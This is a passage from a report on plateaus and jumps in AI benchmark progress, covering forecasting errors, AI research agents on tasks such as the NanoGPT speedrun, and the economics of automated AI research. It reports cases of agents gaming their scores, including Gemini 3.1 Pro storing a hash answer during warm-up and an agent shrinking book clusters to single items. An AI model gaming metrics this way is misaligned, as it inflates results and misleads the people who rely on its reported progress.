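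One event cannot show that a forecast of 8% was unreasonable, since events with that probability should happen about one time in twelve. Christiano also wrote that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, because few people had worked on automatic theorem proving. He thought one of the four olympiads might happen to suit machines, and the 2025 olympiad did. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the contest had one extremely hard problem and five of easy or medium difficulty, a mix that had occurred only one other time since 2000. Neither company's system solved the extremely hard problem.

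The superforecasters' mistake is harder to excuse because they repeated it. Across MATH, the olympiad and two language benchmarks, they gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. All four results depended on progress in language models, so the four errors were not independent. The participants were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not simply underestimate technology in general.

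By the time of the contest, AlphaProof's silver medal in 2024 had raised the odds in a public prediction market on the question to about 69%.

### The slowdown debate of 2024

In November 2024 many people thought AI as a whole was reaching a plateau, and *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) sets out the evidence. News organisations reported that leading companies were getting smaller returns from larger models, and that OpenAI's next big model, Orion, had disappointed the company in tests. Ilya Sutskever, who had long championed scale, said the gains from bigger models had levelled off. Anthropic and Google had not released new versions of their largest models. High-quality text was also running short, especially in mathematics. The critic Gary Marcus concluded that the field was stuck.

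Others disagreed. Anthropic said it had seen no departure from the usual relationship between scale and performance. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3 and had used about 100 times as much computing, so a 19-month gap was not unusual. Most people in the debate had money or reputation at stake.

A year later, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up. To compare models over several years, it uses an index that combines many benchmarks, because any single test is too hard at first and too easy later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the formula. A model with capability *C* should score σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and *α* depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The expected score is 50% if *C*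 equals *D*, and 73% if *C* is one unit higher and *α* is 1. Epoch AI uses the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores.

Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the index. It then compared a single straight line through these records with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% confidence interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

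With only 17 points, the shape of the curve is uncertain, and Epoch AI did not test whether smooth exponential growth would fit just as well. One number also cannot describe every ability of a model. The individual scores suggest another reading:

| Period | Rise in the record | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22 points | 15 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.5 points | 13 months |
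| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 27 points | 19 months |

The slower pace before the breakpoint is an average of a rapid rise and a nearly flat year. Progress after April 2024 may therefore have been a return to the speed of that rise, although the early scores are very uncertain.

If the index is right, the stall that people sensed was real but had already ended. By September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models had raised the record about 9 points above GPT-4 Turbo's score. The people who sensed a stall were also partly right about scale. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which scored 137 on the index, compared with 128 for the first version of GPT-4o. But o1, a reasoning model apparently built on a much smaller network than GPT-4.5, had already reached 142. As with MATH, people made a sound observation about larger models but drew a poor forecast of overall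 progress from it.

### How often technologies jump

AI may be unusual in this respect, so other technologies are a useful comparison. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2020) examined 37 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. She measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly amounted to more than a century of progress, and five more to between ten and a hundred years. The most extreme was the first nuclear weapons. Explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, and the new weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Another 48 events looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear to be sure.

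AlexNet, probably the most famous break in AI, did not reach the ten-year threshold. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. On that trend it would have been 23.4% in 2012, but the version of AlexNet that AI Impacts used had an error rate of 16.4%. The extra 7 points equal about three years of progress at 2.4 points a year. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives estimates of four and six years, using other measures of error. None of these estimates is precise, because the trend is based on only two earlier contests.

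Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not very rare. Grace's study cannot be used to estimate how often they occur in AI benchmarks, because she was looking for jumps and probably chose trends where they seemed likely. Her measure also does not work on a true plateau, because when a score has not moved for years, the earlier rate is close to zero and even a small gain counts as centuries of progress.

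Her most useful finding is that some jumps could have been predicted. Passenger ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane crossed about four times as fast. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but they did not affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Anyone who followed the aeroplanes' range as well as the ships' speed could have seen the jump coming.

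### Early signs

Several AI plateaus had a similar hidden trend, in which a component of the eventual solution improved before the main score did:

| Task | Early sign | Break | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Deep networks did well on TIMIT's short recordings, 2009 | Switchboard, 2011 | 2 years |
| Go | Networks predicted 55% of expert moves, late 2014 | Victory over Fan Hui, October 2015 | 10 months |
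| Proteins | Contact precision reached 47%, 2016 | AlphaFold, 2018, and AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 2 to 4 years |
| Olympiad | AlphaProof's silver medal, July 2024 | Gold, July 2025 | 1 year |

The sign of a coming break in protein structure prediction was the easiest to recognise at the time. Independent assessors published the scores for predicting contacts, which had been stuck near 20% for over a decade, and biologists already knew that enough correct contacts would determine a protein's fold. The rise to 27% in 2014 could have been an accident of that year's proteins, but the later rise to 47% was too large to explain that way.

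In Go, the sign was clear to at least some specialists. Huang and Silver, who worked on the move-predicting network, went on to build AlphaGo. An outsider could have seen that a network without any search had matched a large tree search and that nobody had yet combined the two, but would have had to guess how much stronger the combination would be.

The break in speech recognition was harder to predict. Researchers who remembered the disappointing neural networks of two decades earlier had good reason to doubt the 2009 results. At the time it was only plausible, not yet obvious, that extra layers and faster hardware would make the difference.

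Lists of early signs also leave out false alarms, such as the decade of reported gains in document retrieval, any of which could have been mistaken for the start of a break. An early result deserves more weight if it beats a strong, well-tuned baseline and directly measures whatever has been limiting progress on the task.

### What a flat curve says about the next two years

The ten plateaus compared in the previous section lasted about 76 years in total. About 19 of those years fell within two years of a plateau's end, so at a random moment during a plateau, the chance that progress would resume within two years was 25%. Go accounts for three decades of the total, and without it the figure is 37%. Both figures are too high for flat curves in general, because they leave out every plateau that has not ended. Ott and colleagues' rough share of 39% for curves that stalled and then jumped has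 no time limit, and it has the problems described at the start of the report. For a benchmark that is well below its ceiling and that capable people are still working on, one in five seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that progress will resume within two years.

During a plateau, the most likely outcome is that the score will barely change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because most of the 38 questions concerned slow changes or rare events. But the rule fails badly on questions where a plateau ends.

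A forecast should allow for both a continued plateau and a jump instead of averaging them. Suppose a benchmark has been stuck at 20%. If there is an 80% chance it will still be near 20% in two years and a 20% chance it will have jumped to around 60%, the average is 28%, which neither outcome would produce. The MATH forecasters predicted a number like this. One of them, Eli Lifland, later said he would probably have given more weight to high scores if the software had let him combine separate scenarios.

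The one-in-five estimate should rise if AI performance on a component of the task is improving quickly, if a method that works on similar tasks is still untried on this one, or if a well-funded group has just started work. It should also rise if the benchmark is new and few systems have attempted it, as with MATH in 2021. It should fall if people have already tried the obvious new methods with plenty of resources. Once the score has clearly started to move, the recent rate of improvement is a better guide than the years of flatness. Even a forecast based on that rate can be too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year already looked too cautious in early March.

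## Where AI research agents stall today

People found the methods that ended the plateaus described so far. AI agents now do some of this kind of research, by editing a model's training code and running experiments. They often improve quickly and then stall, even on problems where people are still making progress. These stalls happen within an agent's run, and the best score anyone has reached may keep rising in the meantime.

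### The research loop

Most of these agents repeat four steps:

1. *Propose.* A language model suggests a change to the training code, such as a different learning rate, and writes it.
2. *Run.* The system trains a model with the new code.
3. *Measure.* A program scores the result, for example by the trained model's error on text it has not seen.
4. *Keep or discard.* If the score improved, the change stays and becomes part of the new starting point. Otherwise the system undoes it.

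Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a 630-line script from March 2026, made this loop popular. In about two days, its agent tried roughly 700 changes to the training of a small language model and found about 20 that helped. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that together they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes when tuning the code by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

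### The NanoGPT speedrun

An 11% gain is hard to judge without knowing what people could have achieved with the same effort. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has a long record of human progress for comparison. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and try to reach a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

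In April 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified every record in the speedrun. Ideas imported from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas adapted from elsewhere added a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun added a factor of 1.6. Changes that METR rated as shallow or moderate together made training 21 times as fast, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ones. Inventions became more common over time, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones. The early invention was Muon, a training method that much larger models such as Kimi K2 have since adopted.

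Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of these as deep, but four is a small sample, and most of the recent human records are not deep either. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR ran its own agents on the speedrun and compared their costs with those of human researchers. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

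METR estimated the human effort from interviews with two leading contributors and from a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. A 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,500.

Six agents, each using a different model, started from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on the model and GPU time over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. After spending that much, it had made training about 1.3% faster, the same gain people would achieve for that money. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. By the end of their runs, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

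Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero. Their scores seemed to improve, but the gains vanished when METR ran the final code again. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many useless changes and keeps the best result will appear to make progress. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5%, the best of 100 changes that do nothing will look about 1.25% faster on average.

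Some of the real gains were of little use to anyone else. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target, which works only for that exact target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

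The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The gains of 1% to 1.5% do not depend on this estimate, but they may understate what agents can do, because Record 78 already included some changes that agents had found, so fewer easy ones remained.

### The apple-picking model

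If an agent beats people on a budget of $1,000, it doesn't follow that ten such runs would beat them on a budget of $10,000. Cunningham and Shetty explain why by comparing the possible improvements to apples on a tree. The agent is a robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach every branch.

Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. If we spend *h* on people and *a* on agents, and they find apples at rates *p* and *q*, the share of apples left on the tree is

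λ × exp(−*ph* − *qa*) + (1 − λ) × exp(−*ph*)

Suppose there are 100 apples, the agent can reach 40 of them, and it searches ten times as fast as people for the same money. With rates of 1 and 0.1 per $1,000, each would pick this many apples working alone:

| Budget | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 10 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 39 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 86 |

The agent's expenditure horizon is just over $5,000. Running it again for another $5,000 would gain almost nothing, because it has already picked nearly every apple it can reach. The best way to spend $10,000 is to put about $1,800 into the agent first and the rest into people, for a total of 71 apples. A more capable agent would reach higher branches, so its release would bring a quick gain and then another stall.

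Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work. METR measured shorter horizons, since $3,300 pays for only 22 hours at its assumed wage. The shape of the curves also only partly fits the model. Returns diminished quickly, as the model predicts, but the newest AI models were still making small gains after thousands of dollars of spending. The model also can't be used to predict which improvements are out of reach, because it defines a low apple as anything the agent can find.

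### Newer models on the speedrun

In a test called NanoGPT-Bench, the AI company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days on eight GPUs, without internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

A model without internet access can still use other people's solutions that it learned in training. When METR started agents from record 12, set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people added two records later. METR left these runs out of its results. It also checked that none of the models it used could recall any record after 78.

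In August 2026 Prime Intellect reported 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, knew that a better one existed, and tried to approach the human record of 2,600. These are some of the best results:

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed | Length of run |
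|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5's longer run explains only part of its lead. After one day it had already closed 41% of the gap, five times GPT-5.5's share, and it doubled that over the next week. Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since two runs of the same model typically ended their first day about 54 steps apart, or 8% of the gap.

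None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks. They judged only three of the 252 best solutions to be novel. On the speedrun, however, Fable 5 closed most of the gap without a fundamentally new method, and most human records there did not introduce one either.

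Nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's test found the same good ideas, and they differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned a whole type of change after one unlucky run, or mistook a bug in their own code for proof that an idea was bad. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results. They also retested old ideas whenever the recipe changed, because an idea that had made no difference before might now help.

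### Changes that help only together

The keep-or-discard rule prevents an agent from finding changes that help only in combination. Suppose two changes each lower the score by one point but together raise it by three. An agent that tests one change at a time will discard both and never try the pair. Researchers faced the same problem in protein contact prediction, where better methods and more data each achieved little alone. When single changes stopped helping on the speedrun, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each hurt alone and found some that helped together.

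In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. One early idea accounted for about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures. The agent then tried several dozen ideas with little success. Progress resumed after the researchers let it search the literature and gave it more freedom to change the code, so either step could have been the cause. They attribute the agent's preference for small, safe changes mainly to the keep-or-discard rule, and suggest reserving part of the budget for bold ideas.

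Li and colleagues tested a remedy of this kind. They had one language model improve the harness around another. The new harness regularly prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. It also told the agent to work out what the scoring rewards and to restore its best version before finishing. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the harness and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, with no clear gain on unrelated types of task. In one run, the prompt to check for stalled progress led the agent to replace its Python code with C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

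### Repeating the same kind of idea

Agents can also narrow their search as they run. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran an autoresearch loop on four tasks, from training a small language model to writing prompts, and sorted the accepted changes into nine categories. On one task, the variety fell from the equivalent of about six equally common categories at round 30 to about three at round 300. The edits still looked as varied as before because the agent was changing different lines of code for the same purpose.

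At the same time, the agent's gains became less genuine. He and colleagues also scored the results on related tests that the agent could not see. Multiplying each average gain inside the loop by the share that carried over gives these approximate gains on the outside tests:

| Task | Random edits | Plain loop | Loop with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model (fall in error) | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.108 |
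| Following instructions (points) | 3.3 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Reasoning (points) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Writing prompts (points) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 |

The random edits came from a list of changes the language model proposed at the start. Inside the loop, the agent gained about twice as much as this random method, but on the outside tests it was barely ahead. It had mostly learned from feedback how to raise one particular score.

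The remedy favours neglected categories, rejects ideas that closely resemble recently accepted ones, and undoes recent changes if the inside and outside scores drift too far apart. The average share of the gain that carried over rose from 44% to 71% with the first two measures, to 67% with the third alone, and to 79% with all three. On further tests that no part of the system used, the share rose from 41% to 74%. Making the language model's output more random hardly helped.

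Some of the lost gain came from outside tests that measured a different skill, rather than from overfitting. The reasoning agent, for example, practised on school arithmetic, but one of its outside tests was on science. This applied equally to every method, so it does not explain the remedy's advantage.

### Lost and misleading memories

An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long project it loses track of what it has tried. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, measured the cost of this on Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. Ten agents, each responsible for one aspect of training, ran 200 experiments with a shared record of earlier results and 200 without it:

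| | Shared record | No shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements found | 16 | 3 |
| Experiments that exceeded the time limit for evaluation | 19.0% | 61.5% |

Agents without a shared record could not see that the best recipe was already close to the time limit, and they found nothing new in their last 125 experiments. Ten identical agents with a shared record found 10 improvements, and a single agent found 14. Ning and colleagues ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

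Sharing results also affects how much extra computing helps. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent system from Meta on 30 data-science contests. After 72 hours on eight GPUs, its average percentile rank against human entrants was 76.0%. When its parallel agents started afresh each time and shared nothing, the rank was 65.2%, only 1.7 points above the full system's 63.5% on one GPU.

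Written notes don't always stop agents from repeating failed experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of agent research on Amazon's book recommendations. One agent tested a training length of 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions listed this as a failed approach not to be tried again.

Experience can also mislead an agent. When Li and colleagues gave models lessons the models had written after an earlier task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. Claude Opus 4.7, which had learned to save time by storing results for reuse, spent six rounds applying this to a task where almost every input was new.

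### Fixation on the metric

Agents that score their own work can be misled by bugs and lucky data splits. Hambardzumyan and colleagues moved the scoring to a separate program that used the same hidden data throughout. This raised the percentile rank by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 points after 72 hours. Without it, the agents made no progress after the first day. The researchers think earlier systems got worse over time because their scoring was unreliable, not because they had memorised the data. Choosing the final entry with the data that had guided the search made little difference compared with using data the system had never used, which supports this explanation.

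Reliable scoring does not help if the score is a poor measure of what people want. One of the Amazon agents grouped similar books and was scored on how alike the books in each group were. It raised the score by making the groups ever smaller, until many contained a single book. Chandran and colleagues added two more measures of quality, but none of 15 runs met all three targets. The agent never questioned the metric, and people had to redesign the task.

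In a test of how fast a program could compute a hash (a short code derived from a file), Gemini 3.1 Pro stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Li and colleagues report that this raised its best score by 0.620 without making the calculation faster.

### Costly experiments

An autoresearch experiment takes about five minutes, so a mistake wastes little time. In the larger of the two Amazon systems, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, and 18% of them failed for technical reasons. The agent also did not consider the time or compute an experiment would take when it chose what to try next.

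Chandran and colleagues added a second agent that corrected the code before each run. The first time they used it, it fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have left seven of eight GPUs idle for more than ten hours. A third agent, the critic, suggested a new direction whenever progress stalled. These are the best results at each stage, measured by how often six recommendations included the next book a customer bought:

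| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Engineers, after four weeks of work | 3.79% |
| Agent that could change only settings and model design | 3.73% |
| Agent that could rewrite all the training code | 4.17% |
| The same, with a code fixer | 5.48% |
| The same, with a code fixer and a critic | 6.90% |

The table overstates what each new agent added, because the stages ran in sequence and later systems also benefited from earlier discoveries. The final score is the best of 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%. The clearest evidence for the critic is that after it attributed the problem to the input data rather than the model, the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% within three experiments. The critic was itself a language model, so no person had to redirect the agent.

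### Research without an automatic score

All of these agents could run an experiment and get a score. Agents that can do this sometimes outdo experienced people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

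Choosing which research to do is harder to score, because the value of a proposal may not be clear until long after someone has carried it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with those of experts. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. The models could not run experiments, which put them at a disadvantage compared with Anthropic's agents.

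In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With 92 pairs the standard error is about 5 points, so the test cannot show whether these models are worse than the August ones or whether Astra is really worse than guessing. But chance is 27 points below the human estimate, a gap too large to be noise.

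## Whether automated AI research as a whole would stall

When an agent runs out of useful changes on one task, people can give it another. But if AI did nearly all AI research, a stall could affect the whole field. In economists' models, when that would happen depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and whether more researchers can make up for limited computing power.

### Returns to research

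The standard model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. A low *r* means ideas quickly get harder to find.

While people do the research, a low *r* need not slow progress, as long as the workforce keeps growing fast enough. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, so the time it takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*)/2. That factor is 0.79 if *r* is 1.5 and 1.35 if *r* is 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four take:

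| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Third | 3.8 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 19.7 |

With *r* at 1.5, progress accelerates. The formula gives infinitely many doublings within the first 29 months, so some other limit must take over before then. With *r* at 0.7, progress slows but does not stop, and efficiency still rises 32-fold in about five years. Diminishing returns alone would therefore cause a slowdown rather than a plateau.

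### Estimates of *r*

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated *r* for five kinds of software. The figure for chess is a single best estimate, and the others are 90% intervals:

| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 0.2 to 3.1 |

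Only for SAT solvers does the whole interval for *r* lie above 1. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1, but even there the evidence is weak because Erdil and colleagues could not correct for reverse causation, such as success attracting more effort. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises their results as an *r* of about 1.25.

A cruder method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both triple every year, which puts *r* at 1, the boundary between acceleration and fading. It also lists estimates for recent large models in which efficiency increases by a factor of 2.5 to 10 each year. With the same growth in effort, *r* would be between 0.8 and 2.1. Erdil and colleagues warn that this method probably overstates returns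 substantially in chess.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that *r* may well be high enough for AI to keep accelerating its own development without any more chips. They consider two obstacles: training a new model takes months, and testing ideas often takes a lot of computing. They think there are ways around both. For example, better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for training runs and experiments in the past, so both could speed up as the rest of AI development does.

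### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to this argument is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and researchers cannot replace each other, a laboratory with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would have a long queue of untested ideas.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, the inputs substitute for each other fairly well. If it is 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. The table shows how much research effort rises when a laboratory has more researchers but no more computing, using the standard formula and assuming that the two inputs start out equally important:

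| Number of researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many researchers the laboratory adds. Even if σ is 1, researchers account for only half of research effort, so the *r* of 1.5 in the earlier example is effectively 0.75, and progress slows instead of accelerating.

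Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. They got two opposite answers:

| How they counted computing | Estimate of σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 2.58 | Good substitutes |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10, indistinguishable from 0 | Needed in fixed proportions |

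Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing can replace staff. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if staff could not replace large experiments.

The second estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction does not matter, but any constant fraction means that the number of large experiments never changes, and that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. They also had only 27 observations, and their headcounts included staff who did no research.

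Which count is better depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so small tests would have understated it. But the Muon optimizer came from the tiny models of the NanoGPT speedrun and works in much larger ones. Automated researchers might also become better than people at extrapolating from small tests, which would ease the bottleneck without new chips.

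### Growth spurts

Like a shortage of chips, duplicated work among AI researchers could weaken the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for such duplication in its model. If the pace of progress rises only with the square root of research effort, a hundred times the effort brings ten times the pace. Duplication is a real risk when the researchers are copies of one model, and even different models found nearly all the same good ideas in Prime Intellect's speedrun test.

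AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI improves one component and slows when another becomes the bottleneck. The spurts would resemble the runs of individual agents, which improve quickly and then stall.

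Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and showed AI progress speeding up in 2024. Their figures imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If *r* is 1, progress accelerates only if those points at least double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

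The best available figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Even if they are right, productivity rose by only 9% per point, compounded. But this is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each point is rising.

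### What the record of plateaus suggests

One argument against a lasting stall is that all ten plateaus compared earlier ended, usually with the help of a new method, and automated researchers could try enormous numbers of new methods without tiring. We can test this argument by asking which plateaus a huge team of researchers could have ended early with the hardware and data of the time.

Automated research could plausibly have ended the first Go plateau sooner, because random rollouts existed in 1993 and the missing step was to combine them with a growing tree. The gain might have been only a few years, since the method needed fast processors. The same applies to Montezuma's Revenge, because better exploration ran on modest machines. It applies only partly to the ARC puzzles. A small network trained on each puzzle could probably have equalled the winning score of 2020, but o3's scores needed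 far more computing.

In most of the other cases, extra researchers would have had to wait. AlphaGo and the deep speech networks needed GPUs, the new object detectors needed both GPUs and ImageNet, and progress on Winograd sentences and document retrieval needed large pretrained language networks. Biologists could have invented better statistics for protein contacts sooner, but many proteins had too few known relatives for those statistics to work. The record therefore supports the argument in only two or three cases out of ten.

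When data is scarce, researchers can sometimes find a way to generate more. AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof all learned from examples that programs had generated, which worked because a program could score the games or check the proofs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same pattern more widely. Systems improved themselves most where a strong verifier, such as a proof checker, judged the results, and least where they relied on their own assessment. The survey covers little of the most advanced work, because companies publish only part of it.

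No such verifier exists for RNA structures. A program can propose millions of them, but laboratory measurements are still needed to find out which are right. These measurements are slow, and they would limit a million AI researchers about as much as a hundred human researchers.

Benchmark plateaus are also an unreliable guide to whether a whole field would stall, because a field can change its goal while a benchmark's scoring stays fixed. When larger pretraining runs began to give disappointing results in 2024, companies moved on to reasoning models and overall progress sped up. This flexibility makes a field less likely to stall than progress on a single benchmark, but it also makes a stall harder to notice. AI might keep getting better at tasks that a program can score, including much of AI research, while its progress slows on work that is harder to measure.

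Past plateaus also often ended with the help of ideas or tools from outside the stalled field. Go programmers adopted neural networks designed for photographs, document retrieval researchers adopted a pretrained language network, and researchers across AI used graphics chips developed for video games. If all of AI research stalled, there would be fewer other fields to borrow from.

All ten plateaus ended while computers were getting faster, so they are poor evidence about what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is in fact growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth slowed sharply, the historical record would become a less useful guide.

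### Anthropic's acceleration

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

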